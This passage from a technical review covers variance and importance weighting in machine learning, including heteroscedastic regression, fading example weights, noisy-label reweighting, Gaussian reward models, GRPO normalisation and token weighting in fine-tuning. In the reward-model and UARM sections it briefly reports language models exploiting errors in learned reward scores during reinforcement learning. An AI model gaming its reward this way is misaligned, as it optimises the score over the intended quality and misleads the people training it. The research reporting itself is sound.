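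| Dataset | Mean, diagonal search | Mean, beta-NLL | Standard deviation, diagonal search | Standard deviation, beta-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Concrete | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Housing | 1.22 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Power | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Yacht | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.33 |
| Climate simulation | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

In the follow-up, the search gives better standard deviations on all five real or simulated-climate datasets, but the means are less consistent. Its error on the housing data is 1.22, which is no better than predicting the average price for every house, since the labels have a variance of about 1. The search seems to have picked a model that treats the signal as noise. In the 2023 paper, beta-NLL had an error of 340 on the yacht data, compared with 0.01 in the follow-up, so the earlier comparison greatly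 overstated the advantage over beta-NLL.

### Fitting the variance afterwards

Jordahn and colleagues object to penalising the mean. Large networks can keep improving on new data after they fit every training label, so a penalty that prevents them from fitting every label might reduce accuracy. Tuning penalties is also often impractical for very large models. Jordahn and colleagues therefore fit the variance afterwards, on held-out examples.

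One method attaches a linear variance predictor to each internal layer of the trained network. Each predictor learns separately by minimising the negative log-likelihood. The final prediction averages the resulting bell curves, which all have the same mean. In most tests, intermediate layers predicted the variance better than the last layer did.

The table gives the NLL on test data, where lower is better. The last two rows are for properties of small molecules. Jordahn and colleagues also used the held-out data for the other methods, rescaling their variances by a constant. Without this rescaling, the jointly trained networks had extremely poor likelihoods.

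| Target | Constant variance | Ordinary NLL | Beta-NLL | Fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Year of a song | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Internal energy | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −3.46 |
| Polarisability | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −1.04 |

The method gains most on internal energy, where it gives the correct value about 1.8 times the probability density that beta-NLL does, as a geometric mean. It does worse on house prices and polarisability. On a closely related energy target, even with 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% the size of the training set, it beat the jointly trained networks.

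The method also works on models that are too expensive to retrain. With 10,000 held-out molecules, it lowered the NLL of UMA, a large model that predicts molecular energies, from 0.29 with a constant variance to −1.36. It lowered the NLL of a second such model, AllScAIP, from −0.35 to −1.94.

These results do not really test the objection to penalising the mean. Jordahn and colleagues stopped training each of the smaller networks when its mean predictions did best on held-out data, and early stopping is itself a form of regularisation. They also added no wrong labels, and fitting every training example is more likely to do harm when some labels are wrong.

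Jordahn and colleagues did not see joint training damage the mean, a finding relevant to the feedback loop in the previous section. They suggest that other researchers may have stopped training too early because they monitored the likelihood. A collapsing variance can make the held-out likelihood worse while the mean is still improving. This may explain some of the earlier failures, but not the one on Seitzer and colleagues' sine curve.

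### Weights that fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether fixed example weights still matter once a network can fit all its training labels. A classifier with fixed weights has no variance that could collapse.

Their main experiment used 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 passes through the data, once with each of 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. They then measured the share of test images each network classified as dogs. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on this share. By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of equal weights.

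The networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which raised the 82% figure slightly. Even so, the weights seem to have mattered no more than chance differences between runs.

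The effect of weighting also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases. Users typically train this model for three or four passes through the data, but the predictions under the more extreme weightings took over 100 passes to settle. Weighting may therefore appear to work in ordinary practice only because training stops early.

Flipping 5% of the labels in each class did not restore the effect of weighting. The two classes then overlapped in principle, but the network could still fit every training label. Byrd and Lipton also removed some of the cat or dog images. The network then predicted the larger class more often, and giving that class less weight did not correct the imbalance.

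Penalising the squared parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the example weights' effect, but dropout did not. The weights also had some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but not after Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. They could not explain this result. They also point out that L2 regularisation is difficult to use in practice, because the effect of the weights then depends on a penalty that users normally choose for other reasons.

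### A two-photograph example

The fading is easiest to follow with two photographs and one measured feature x. A car has x = −1 and an ambulance has x = 1. The model's logit for "ambulance" is ax + b, so it switches from "car" to "ambulance" at x = −b/a. Suppose the ambulance has weight 100 and the car weight 1. With an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy for well-fitted examples, the objective is

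100 exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b))

If a and b start at zero and the learning rate is small, the equations have an exact solution. After a training time t, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps,

a + b = log(1 + 200t)

a − b = log(1 + 2t)

With equal weights, the boundary would always be at zero. The heavier weight pushes it towards the car, but the push wears off:

| Training time t | Boundary |
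|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.96 |
| 1 | −0.66 |
| 100 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | −0.19 |
| 100,000,000 | −0.11 |

The weight's total contribution to b approaches a fixed value, half the logarithm of 100, or 2.3. But the model can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, so a keeps growing. The influence of b fades very slowly because a grows only with the logarithm of t.

Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights. A new photograph at x = −0.25 gets the label "ambulance" if training stops at t = 100 and "car" if it stops at t = 10,000. An L2 penalty also preserves the effect by limiting the size of a. With a penalty of ½λ(a² + b²), the boundary settles at −0.36 for λ = 0.02 and at −0.22 for λ = 0.0002. The weights are the same in both cases, which illustrates Byrd and Lipton's complaint. Dropout does not stop the parameters from growing, which may be why it does not preserve the effect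 of the weights.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove the general result for linear models in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If some straight boundary separates the classes, gradient descent approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. The position of this boundary depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. The gap between the learned boundary and this one shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, as in the example.

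A similar result has been proved for certain neural networks as the L2 penalty approaches zero. The proof requires that the layers have no bias terms and that every training example's weight lie between two positive limits.

Weights still affect the speed of training. The proof for linear models implies that training approaches the final boundary sooner when the examples nearest to it have the largest weights. These are the uncertain examples, and inverse-variance weighting gives them the smallest weights. But the theory assumes every label is correct, so it doesn't justify giving large weights to uncertain examples that are mislabelled.

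The weights have a lasting effect when a model cannot separate the classes. In the simplest case, two identical photographs have different labels, so no model can fit both. A large network can often distinguish even very similar photographs and fit both labels, so weighting is better justified for small models that cannot fit all their data.

Xu and colleagues also expect the effect to fade when a second model learns the weights jointly with the classifier. In a small experiment, the learned weights first favoured examples near the boundary, then all approached the same value. Part of this was inevitable, because both models minimised the same weighted loss, and lowering any weight reduces that loss.

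### Weights learned from clean examples

Methods such as REVAR avoid that problem by choosing weights that improve results on held-out examples. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) analyse a version in which the held-out labels are all correct. Like REVAR, this version adjusts the weights after a trial update of the classifier, and it keeps them between 0 and 1.

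For two classes with labels +1 and −1, the change in the weight of example i is approximately proportional to

uᵢ × Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)uⱼ

The sum covers the clean examples, and u is the prediction minus the label. K measures how similarly two examples affect the network, and is positive if fitting one example pushes the prediction for the other in the same direction. At the start, every prediction is zero, so u is minus the label. An example then gains weight if its label agrees with the labels of similar clean examples.

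Suppose a car is wrongly labelled "ambulance" (+1). Its similarity is 0.5 to a clean car (−1) and −0.5 to a clean ambulance (+1). The formula gives −1 × (0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1)) = −1, so the example's weight falls. With the correct label, the result would be +1 and the weight would rise.

Zhang and colleagues prove that training then goes through three stages:

- Alignment: the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1, and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0.
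- Filtering: the weights stay there while the classifier learns from the correct labels.
- Post-filtering: the errors on the clean examples have become so small that approximation errors can outweigh the signal, and mislabelled examples may regain some weight.

The last stage follows from the factor uⱼ. If the errors on the clean examples shrink from 1 to 0.01, the signal for the mislabelled car becomes 100 times weaker. In a test with two kinds of handwritten digit, the weights of mislabelled examples drifted slowly to slightly above zero late in training.

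This guarantee is stronger than those from earlier theory. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Zhai and colleagues that many reweighting schemes do no better than ordinary training in very large networks. But that proof assumes that every weight approaches a positive limit, and here the weights of mislabelled examples reach zero.

The guarantee holds only for very wide networks trained with squared error and a small learning rate. It also assumes that K is positive for every pair of examples from the same class and negative for every pair from different classes. Zhang and colleagues can relax this assumption to allow a constant shift in K, but rare examples could still violate the relaxed condition. If an unusual ambulance resembles the clean cars more than the clean ambulances, the same formula drives its weight to zero even though its label is correct.

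Their own method, feature-based reweighting (FBR), skips the trial step. It compares the network's internal features for each training example with those for the clean examples, after subtracting the clean examples' average. It then shifts the similarities so that, on average, only the most similar class has a positive value. The example's weight rises if that class matches its label and falls otherwise. Because FBR uses labels in place of the errors u, its signal does not vanish when the network fits the clean examples.

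The table gives accuracy in percent. FINE, an earlier method that selects examples by their features, was the strongest competitor in most of the CIFAR tests.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | FINE | FBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 87.0 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 78.2 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 85.0 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 58.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
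| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 42.5 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 42.7 | 61.7 | 73.2 |
| Clothing1M, natural errors | 68.9 | 72.9 | 74.2 |

FBR's gain of 11.5 points over FINE under asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100 stands out. Clean examples are especially useful with this kind of noise because they show which of two similar classes a photograph belongs to. But the comparison favours FBR, which had 2,000 clean labels, while FINE doesn't need any. On Clothing1M, FBR beat the best competing method, which scored 73.3%, by 0.9 points.

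### Removing an example or reducing its weight

In a network that can fit every label, a small positive weight mostly delays the damage from a wrong label. In the two-photograph example, the model's confidence in each label depends only on that photograph's weight multiplied by the training time. The model therefore takes ten times as long to reach a given confidence on a photograph with weight 0.1 as on one with weight 1.

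An example with weight zero never contributes a gradient, however long training lasts, so the network can label a mislabelled car correctly by generalising from other cars. Byrd and Lipton's experiments support this distinction between zero and reduced weights, because removing examples changed the final predictions and reducing their weights did not. The results of Karakulev and colleagues are also consistent with it, since their latent-weight method lost accuracy under pair-flip noise without the step that sets the lowest weights to zero.

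The same distinction applies to correct labels on rare examples. A large network can still eventually learn the unusual ambulance with a weight of 0.1, but it may never learn what such an ambulance looks like if a filter removes the example. Filtering is therefore better when the method can reliably identify wrong labels, and reducing weights is safer when the method might confuse them with rare examples.

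When a network can fit every training label, reducing the weights of some examples has a lasting effect only with early stopping or a penalty on the parameters. Training should stop after the network has learned most of the correct labels but before it memorises the wrong ones. Rare examples make the stopping point harder to choose, because the network tends to learn them late, and low weights delay this further.

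## Variance weighting in language model training

Developers usually fine-tune a language model for only a few passes through the data, so the effect of example weights has little time to fade. A weight can apply to a whole answer or to a single token, which is a word or part of a word. High variance can come from noise, such as disagreement between people or an unreliable score. It can also come from a problem that the model solves only some of the time, and the model may learn a lot from such a problem.

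### Reward models that predict a variance

A reward model scores the answers that a language model writes. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 is sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The reward model then scores new answers during reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write high-scoring answers more often.

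Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 80% of people prefer the first of two answers, their scores should differ by 1.39. But everyone might find the second answer slightly worse, or some people might love it while most dislike it. The model cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes the same amount of noise for every answer.

A Gaussian reward model predicts a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer. The probability that people prefer answer 1 becomes

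Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the means differ by 2, this probability is 92% when both standard deviations are 1 and 64% when both are 4. A high variance also weakens the training signal from surprising choices. If people choose the answer with the lower mean, the pull on the difference between the means is 1.32 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

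Choices alone do not determine both the means and the standard deviations. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that adding a constant to every mean leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged. For example, means of 3 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give the same probabilities as means of 30 and 10 with standard deviations of 10.

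These two changes are fairly harmless for weighting, since they preserve the ranking of the answers and the ratios between inverse-variance weights. Training on a single pair of answers causes more trouble, because one probability has to determine two means and two standard deviations. The network can fit a split vote by moving the means together or by raising either standard deviation. When Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian model on HelpSteer2, a set of human choices, the model's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated.

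### Two anchor labels

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of "yes", and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve with those shares below them. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and two answers each exceed the high threshold half the time. The first exceeds the low threshold 84% of the time, so z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and s = 2. The second exceeds it 98% of the time, so z₁ is about 2 and s is about 1. Both answers have a mean of 1, but we can infer from the labels that the first answer's quality is about twice as variable.

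In practice the anchor labels came from three other models. Skywork is an existing reward model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are language models that graded each answer on six qualities. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each model's scores, then trained on the human choices and the anchor labels together.

This departs from the theory, which assumes that the anchor labels and the human choices reflect the same varying quality. Each source gave each answer only one score, and therefore one pair of labels. The learned standard deviation thus partly measures how hard it is for the network to predict the source's labels, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

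The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The base models are versions of Llama 3 with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters.

| Base model and training data | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | V4-Pro anchors | V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
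| 3B, MultiPref | 71.7 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |

Predicting a variance without anchors sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Anchors help a great deal on MultiPref, but with the largest model on HelpSteer2, two of the three anchor sources do slightly worse than no anchors.

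The network may also be learning to copy the sources' judgements. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so copying some of its judgements would raise accuracy even in a model with no variance. Copying cannot fully explain the results, because V4-Flash scores only 81.7% and some models trained with its labels do better. Adding the same labels to an ordinary reward model would separate the effect of copying from that of variance, but Fang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

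They also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the choices with a much larger reward model. The anchored models chose better answers than the others. Ranking answers by a low quantile instead of the mean improved the choices further. For example, an answer with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 has a 25th percentile of 0.65, while one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 has a 25th percentile of 1.16, so the second, less uncertain answer ranks higher. In reinforcement learning, results stayed stable with the anchored models but soon deteriorated with the plain Gaussian model, as the language model learned to exploit errors in the scores.

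### Answers with unreliable rewards

Many developers now use a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers, and a reward model or an automatic checker gives each one a reward. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

The advantage multiplies the answer's gradient. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

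One unreliable reward can distort the advantages of a whole group of answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, and a long answer full of buzzwords gets 20. The mean reward over four answers is 9, so the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one has +1.66.

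Their June 2026 method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict a range of quantiles for each reward. It uses held-out data to turn these into an interval that should contain the true reward 90% of the time, and converts the interval's width into a noise variance nᵢ for answer i. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards gives an estimate S of the genuine variance between answers. The new advantage is

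S/(S + nᵢ) × (reward − group mean)/√S

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for the other three. The group's rewards have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is 25.75, so S is about 18. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because UARM still uses the ordinary group mean, which the long answer has pulled up. A mean weighted by inverse variance would fix this.

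The formula can also remove almost all of a group's influence. If the long answer's noise variance were 200, the average noise would exceed the variance of the rewards and S would be almost zero. UARM makes this more likely by overestimating the noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.64, but 1.64 is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve to the edge of that interval. It should divide half the width, so its noise variance is four times too large.

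Pan and colleagues tested how well the interval widths identify reliable scores. They kept the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals and measured the share of the variance in the true scores that the predictions explained:

| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

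The intervals clearly help find reliable scores, though the improvement over the best existing method is small. The abstract also says that UARM reduces the exploitation of reward errors, but the paper leaves reinforcement learning tests to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the new advantages improve a language model.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The effect of GRPO's division is easiest to calculate when a checker rewards each answer with 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive it exactly for the first update on a group of answers. If a share p of the group is correct, the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1 − p)). Before the division, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − p and each incorrect one −p. Averaged over the group, the correct answers have a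 total weight of p(1 − p), or σ², in the update, and the incorrect ones have the same weight with the opposite sign. Dividing by σ changes the size of each weight from σ² to σ.

| Correct answers out of 8 | σ | Weight from the division, 1/σ | Strength without division | Strength with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
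| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives a prompt that the model solves one time in eight 1.5 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Its update is still smaller (0.33 against 0.50), because the division only partly makes up for the weaker signal.

The weight 1/σ is the inverse of a standard deviation, like beta-NLL's weight at β = 0.5. But in regression, the variance measures noise in the labels. Here the checker may be perfectly reliable, and the variance comes from the model's mixture of right and wrong answers. A high variance then means that the model can learn a lot from the prompt.

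### Difficulty bias and amplified noise

Training without the division raises the average success rate. If groups are very large, adding the division makes training raise the average of 2 arcsin √p instead, where p is now the model's success rate on a prompt. Raising that rate from 5% to 10% then counts 1.9 times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. The developers of a variant called Dr. GRPO described this uneven weighting as a difficulty bias and removed the division.

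Bay and Yearick measured the bias on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates from 64 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would contribute 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. Small groups limit the bias because their answers often all get the same reward, which leaves nothing to reweight. On Big-Math, this would happen to 44% of groups of eight. A method called DAPO discards such groups and draws new ones.

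The extra weight can also help with hard problems. In the simulation, the average success rate on the initially hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with division by σ and 88% without it. Part of this difference may come from larger steps, since σ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The simulation also gave each problem its own parameter, so learning one problem could not interfere with another.

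Learned rewards cause a more serious problem. Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 5, 5.01, 4.99 and 5. Their advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, the same as for scores of 5, 8, 2 and 5. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1, the differences in the first group are probably meaningless, yet they influence training as much as those in the second.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested removing the division. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, with rewards from a learned model and groups of eight. The language model GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on creative writing prompts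 from 61.1% to 68.1%.

Scores also rose, from 48.5% to 53.8% and from 65.3% to 71.9%, when they multiplied the reward by a measure of how much an answer's wording differed from that of the others. With a measure based on meaning, the AlpacaEval score rose from 51.6% to 55.2%, but the creative writing score fell from 69.7% to 68.8%. The experiment supports dropping the division for learned rewards, but dropping it also changes the size of the updates, so better step sizes may explain some of the gain. Li and colleagues report little effect on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards.

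Some methods go further and discard prompts whose rewards barely differ. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied language models that act over several turns, for example to navigate websites. They sorted prompts by reward variance and measured how much of the gradient came from the task and how much from regularisation (penalties that keep the model close to its starting point and its answers varied). The task gradient grew with the variance, while the regularisation gradient stayed constant. Regularisation therefore dominated the updates for low-variance prompts, and the model drifted towards reasoning that looked varied but hardly depended on the prompt.

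Wang and colleagues rank prompts by reward variance and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. With variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a share of 70%, they keep the first two prompts. They report better performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution. Their filter favours high-variance prompts, unlike GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, which gives extra weight to low-variance ones.

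### Adaptation to local curvature

The best argument for the division is about step sizes. In gradient descent, a safe step is inversely proportional to the curvature of the objective, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove for a simplified model that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). When the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, the success rate changes slowly and a larger step is safe.

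This bound alone does not justify dividing by p(1 − p), because the curvature can increase during a step. Ge and colleagues show that over a suitably small region the curvature is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation that GRPO uses. Dividing by this standard deviation multiplies their bound on how slowly training converges, averaged over prompts, by 2.5 times the average standard deviation. The division therefore improves the bound if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. If the model solved every prompt half the time, the average would be 0.5 and the bound would be worse.

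The proof assumes that learning one prompt does not affect the others. Measurements on a real model showed that this was nearly true at first but less so as training continued. The link between variance and curvature held moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and estimated curvature at the same point in training.

Ge and colleagues propose IS-GRPO to avoid the assumption. It draws prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards and keeps GRPO's division by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so training follows the gradient of the plain success rate, without the difficulty bias. The method rarely draws prompts that the model always solves or always fails.

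The table compares the methods on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight. The first three columns show the final accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version on the problems it was trained on, averaged over the last three checks. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

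| Method | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 | 7B model, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by each prompt's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| No division | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |
| IS-GRPO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 87.1 |

On the smaller model, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation added 2 to 4 points. Ge and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the comparison did not favour GRPO. On hard problems, the gap peaked at about 7 points after 300 of the 500 steps, when success rates differed most between prompts. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation gave smaller gains, which suggests that adapting to each prompt matters.

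On the larger model, the first three methods are indistinguishable. That model already solved 68% of the training problems at the start, so few prompts had mixed answers, and those that did had similar success rates. In a separate experiment on harder problems, scores on a held-out competition test were about 6 points higher with the division than without it, but this was a single run.

The experiments for and against dividing by the standard deviation are consistent with each other. With a reliable checker, one correct answer out of eight is a real success, and with groups of eight, the weights differ by at most a factor of 1.5. When the rewards come from a learned model, small differences between scores may be due entirely to error, and nothing limits how much the division magnifies them. The division is therefore reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards but hard to justify for noisy scores,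 unless training first discards groups whose rewards barely differ.

### Weighting the tokens of an example answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce example answers one token at a time. The loss is cross-entropy, so tokens the model gives low probability have the most influence. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that such a token may be valuable new information or a mistake.

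Some methods weight each token based on p, the probability the model gives it. DFT multiplies each token's loss by p, which is generalised cross-entropy with q = 1. ProFit ignores tokens with low p. Other methods use the entropy of the whole prediction, which is high when many tokens seem possible. EAFT gives high-entropy tokens more weight, so it reduces the influence of tokens that contradict a confident prediction.

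Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare these signals in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, using the sentence "The answer is, umm essentially", followed by either 5 or 6. They argue that "umm" is noise, that "essentially" could just as well be "basically" or "roughly", and that only the number matters.

Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over about 100 tokens where "umm" appears and over 10 where "essentially" appears. For the number, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "5" and 0.1 to "6". The last column shows the weight from RankTuner, a method that Yu and colleagues propose.

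| Given token | Probability p | Entropy (bits) | Weight by probability | Weight by entropy | RankTuner weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umm | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 1.00 |
| essentially | 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.23 |

Weighting by probability treats "essentially" and "6" alike, although the first is a harmless word choice and the second changes the answer. Weighting by entropy gives "umm" the most influence. It also cannot distinguish "5" from "6", because entropy, like predictive variance, does not depend on the given label.

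RankTuner compares the given token's rank R among the model's predictions with the average rank E under the model's predicted distribution. The weight is 2 raised to the power 1/log₂(E + 1) − 1/log₂(R + 1). For "6", R is 2 and E is 1.1, so the weight is about 1.2. For "essentially", R is about 5 and E is 5.5, so the weight is close to 1. The weight stays between 0.5 and 2, so RankTuner is a much gentler correction than the other two.

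The methods treat high-entropy tokens differently because they rest on different assumptions about where the mistakes are. Supporters of entropy weighting expect a model to have more to learn where it is uncertain, and they suspect a mistake in the data when the given token contradicts a confident prediction. Yu and colleagues assume that a high-entropy token is probably replaceable, and that a contradicted confident prediction is the model's error, which training needs to correct. Suppose the model confidently predicts 5 and the example gives 6. RankTuner raises the weight of the 6, which helps if 6 is correct but reinforces a mistake if the correct answer is 5. Probability and entropy can't distinguish these two cases, so the best choice of method depends on how accurate the example answers are.

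Yu and colleagues tested the methods by inserting noise tokens into the training text and counting how many landed among the 10% of tokens with the highest weights. Entropy weighting put 55% of the noise tokens there, probability weighting 40% and RankTuner 26%. Random selection would have put 10% there, so all three methods gave noise tokens disproportionately high weights. The test did not cover wrong answers, which are harder for RankTuner to handle than inserted tokens. Yu and colleagues report that RankTuner improves mathematical reasoning on several models compared with methods that use only probability or only entropy.

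### Adjusting the model after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues argue that a token weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge the pull towards a token but cannot reverse it. Their method, SCALE, first fine-tunes the model with equal weights and stores the changes separately from the original parameters. It then freezes both and trains small gates that multiply the changes at each token and in each part of the network. A gate of 1 keeps the change, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 strengthens it.

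The gates learn only to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions. The table shows average percent accuracy over 16 attempts at each mathematics problem.

| Model | DFT | SCALE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.7 | 36.6 |

SCALE also gave all three models their best average scores on three code-generation tests, at 34.7%, 47.4% and 47.3%. Two of the models scored much higher than with probability weighting, but this does not show that entropy is a better token weight, because SCALE uses entropy to adjust a finished model.

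Reducing entropy makes a model more confident in the answer it already gives the highest probability. Li and colleagues show, in a model with two possible answers, that this helps when the correct answer is already the more likely one and hurts otherwise. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.9, lowering entropy raises that probability further, even if the correct answer is 6.
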